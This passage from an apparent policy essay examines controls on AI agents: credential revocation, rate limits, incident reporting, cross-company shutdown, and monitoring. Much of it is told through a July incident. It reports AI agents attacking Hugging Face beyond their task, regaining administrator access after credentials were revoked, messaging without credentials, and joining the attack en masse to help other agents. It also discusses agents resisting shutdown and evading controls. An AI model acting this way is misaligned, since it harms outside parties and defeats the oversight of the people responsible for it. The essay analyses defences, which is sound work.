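Revoking credentials was a weak defence on its own inside OpenAI. After the company revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, later agents found a way to exchange messages without credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left behind by earlier activity and used it to create new administrator credentials.

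Rate limits might not have helped Hugging Face much. The company recorded more than 17,000 events, an average of about 24 for each of the 700 agents. Some agents surely did far more than others, but an ordinary limit of several hundred requests an hour could have missed most of the agents. Inside OpenAI, a limit might even have delayed the response, because the overload on 4 July led staff to discover the compromised service.

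Request signing would mainly have helped with tracing. But the agents left by routes OpenAI had not approved and worked through other companies' computers, so a signature might have been missing or might have named the wrong company. Identity binding could also have misled investigators, because the exposed tokens belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack.

Closing an agent channel at Hugging Face would have done little to stop the agents, since they came in through ordinary accounts and data-processing systems. Nor would a payment limit have done much, because they used other people's accounts to get access and computing power. Liability came into play afterwards, when California sued.

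### Incident reporting

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the incident on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, according to The Record.

Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. If they had been able to send it to a shared reporting centre that then alerted the address's owner, OpenAI might have made the connection several days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but perhaps early enough to stop the agents before they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

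Chan and colleagues describe a system for collecting reports, filtering out useless ones, and analysing and acting on the rest. They suggest that agents could file reports too. If Ruth's agent received a message with a hidden instruction, it could report the message even if the sender's agent ran on a private computer that no provider can monitor. But attackers could flood the system with false reports to distract investigators, much as careless submitters overwhelmed curl.

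Companies may also stay silent because they fear for their reputations. Chan and colleagues point to confidential reporting in aviation as a way to reduce that fear, though the public and injured parties still need enough information to hold someone responsible. A good report should also explain why the incident happened. The Decoder describes METR's proposal for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's fixes address them. METR's own investigation of the July attack covered neither the causes in training nor OpenAI's planned fixes.

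### Stopping agents across companies

Even within one company, stopping an agent can leave its work running. Suppose Ruth's agent has started several subagents and scheduled a task that will restart it if it stops responding. Ending the agent may then trigger the restart. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents under test, proposes a shutdown controller that uses protected records to find everything connected with an agent. The controller then cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. If the records are incomplete, it may miss some of the work or interrupt unrelated tasks.

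*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a main agent signal its subagents to stop when it shuts down. Because the main agent may fail to send that signal, the framework also proposes capping how many subagents can run at once and giving each a fixed lifespan.

A company can enforce such limits on its own systems. According to Blycha and colleagues, a platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026 can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its isolated environment. But once the agent has passed a task to another company, that company also has to receive the stop order and obey it.

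The July incident provides some evidence that credentials can be revoked across companies, though people did the work by hand. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. If it had not noticed the break-in, credentials that the agents obtained between 10 and 13 July could have remained valid for at least another week.

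The US government had caused a much broader stop a month earlier, when it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and then restored access in stages by 1 July. The stop affected any agent that relied on those models, whoever operated it, because Anthropic controlled the computers running the models. It also cut off users who had done nothing wrong. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model this way after people had downloaded it.

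Researchers are working on more precise ways to revoke agents' permissions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that delegate tasks and keep working in the background. Another proposal, VERA, released in August, covers workflows that several systems share.

The law gives little help in deciding who may order an AI system stopped. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may resume. He also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents, and many involved deepfakes or biased software rather than agents, so the figure does not show how often companies fail to stop an agent. For agentic systems, the technical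 ability to stop them was missing more often than the legal authority.

### A second line of defence, or false confidence?

Supporters of agent infrastructure argue that training can't be the only protection. Perez cites theoretical work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that agents meeting a few seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even if they have to give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen that incentive. Perez concludes that people need controls that work even if the agent isn't willing to stop.

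The July incident supports this argument. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the other agents and because they thought the research would be useful.

Changes to the agent's instructions and software also helped. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard setup for customers could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. This strongly supports continued work on the agent itself, but even a small remaining risk matters when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

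Suppose that after training, agents still attempt a break-in on one task in 1,000, and an outside control blocks nine attempts out of ten. If training and the control fail independently, one task in 10,000 ends in a break-in. But if the first agent to get past the control tells the others how, every later attempt may succeed, and the rate returns to nearly one in 1,000. An outside control therefore works much better when agents can't share ways around it, and when there is another control behind it.

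Critics can reply that many of these systems bind only people who choose to cooperate, and that a criminal running an open-weight agent can ignore them. The problem may get worse. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic published in October. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

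This objection is strong against systems that depend on agents identifying themselves, but weaker against rate limits and narrow credentials, because the service being attacked enforces those on everyone. Controlling honest operators is also more valuable than the objection implies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a well-known company that had not intended the attack, and better controls inside that company could have prevented it.

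Surveillance is a more lasting drawback. A monitor for Ruth's agent would read much of what the agent reads. Chan and colleagues leave open who should have access to the information that oversight layers produce. If only Ruth can see it, the monitor can protect her without revealing her information to others, but a site her agent has harmed would have to ask her or a court for the evidence.

False confidence is also dangerous. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after revoking the agents' credentials, and the more serious attack followed. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" and is adding controls that don't all depend on one another. Outsiders will need to test those controls, because a company's belief that it had isolated its agents was part of the original problem.

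Infrastructure can also increase total harm while making each agent safer. If a new wallet halves harmful purchases per agent but triples the number of people who let agents buy things, harmful purchases rise by 50%. How much the wallet helps contain agents therefore depends on how many of its users would otherwise have given an agent their card number.
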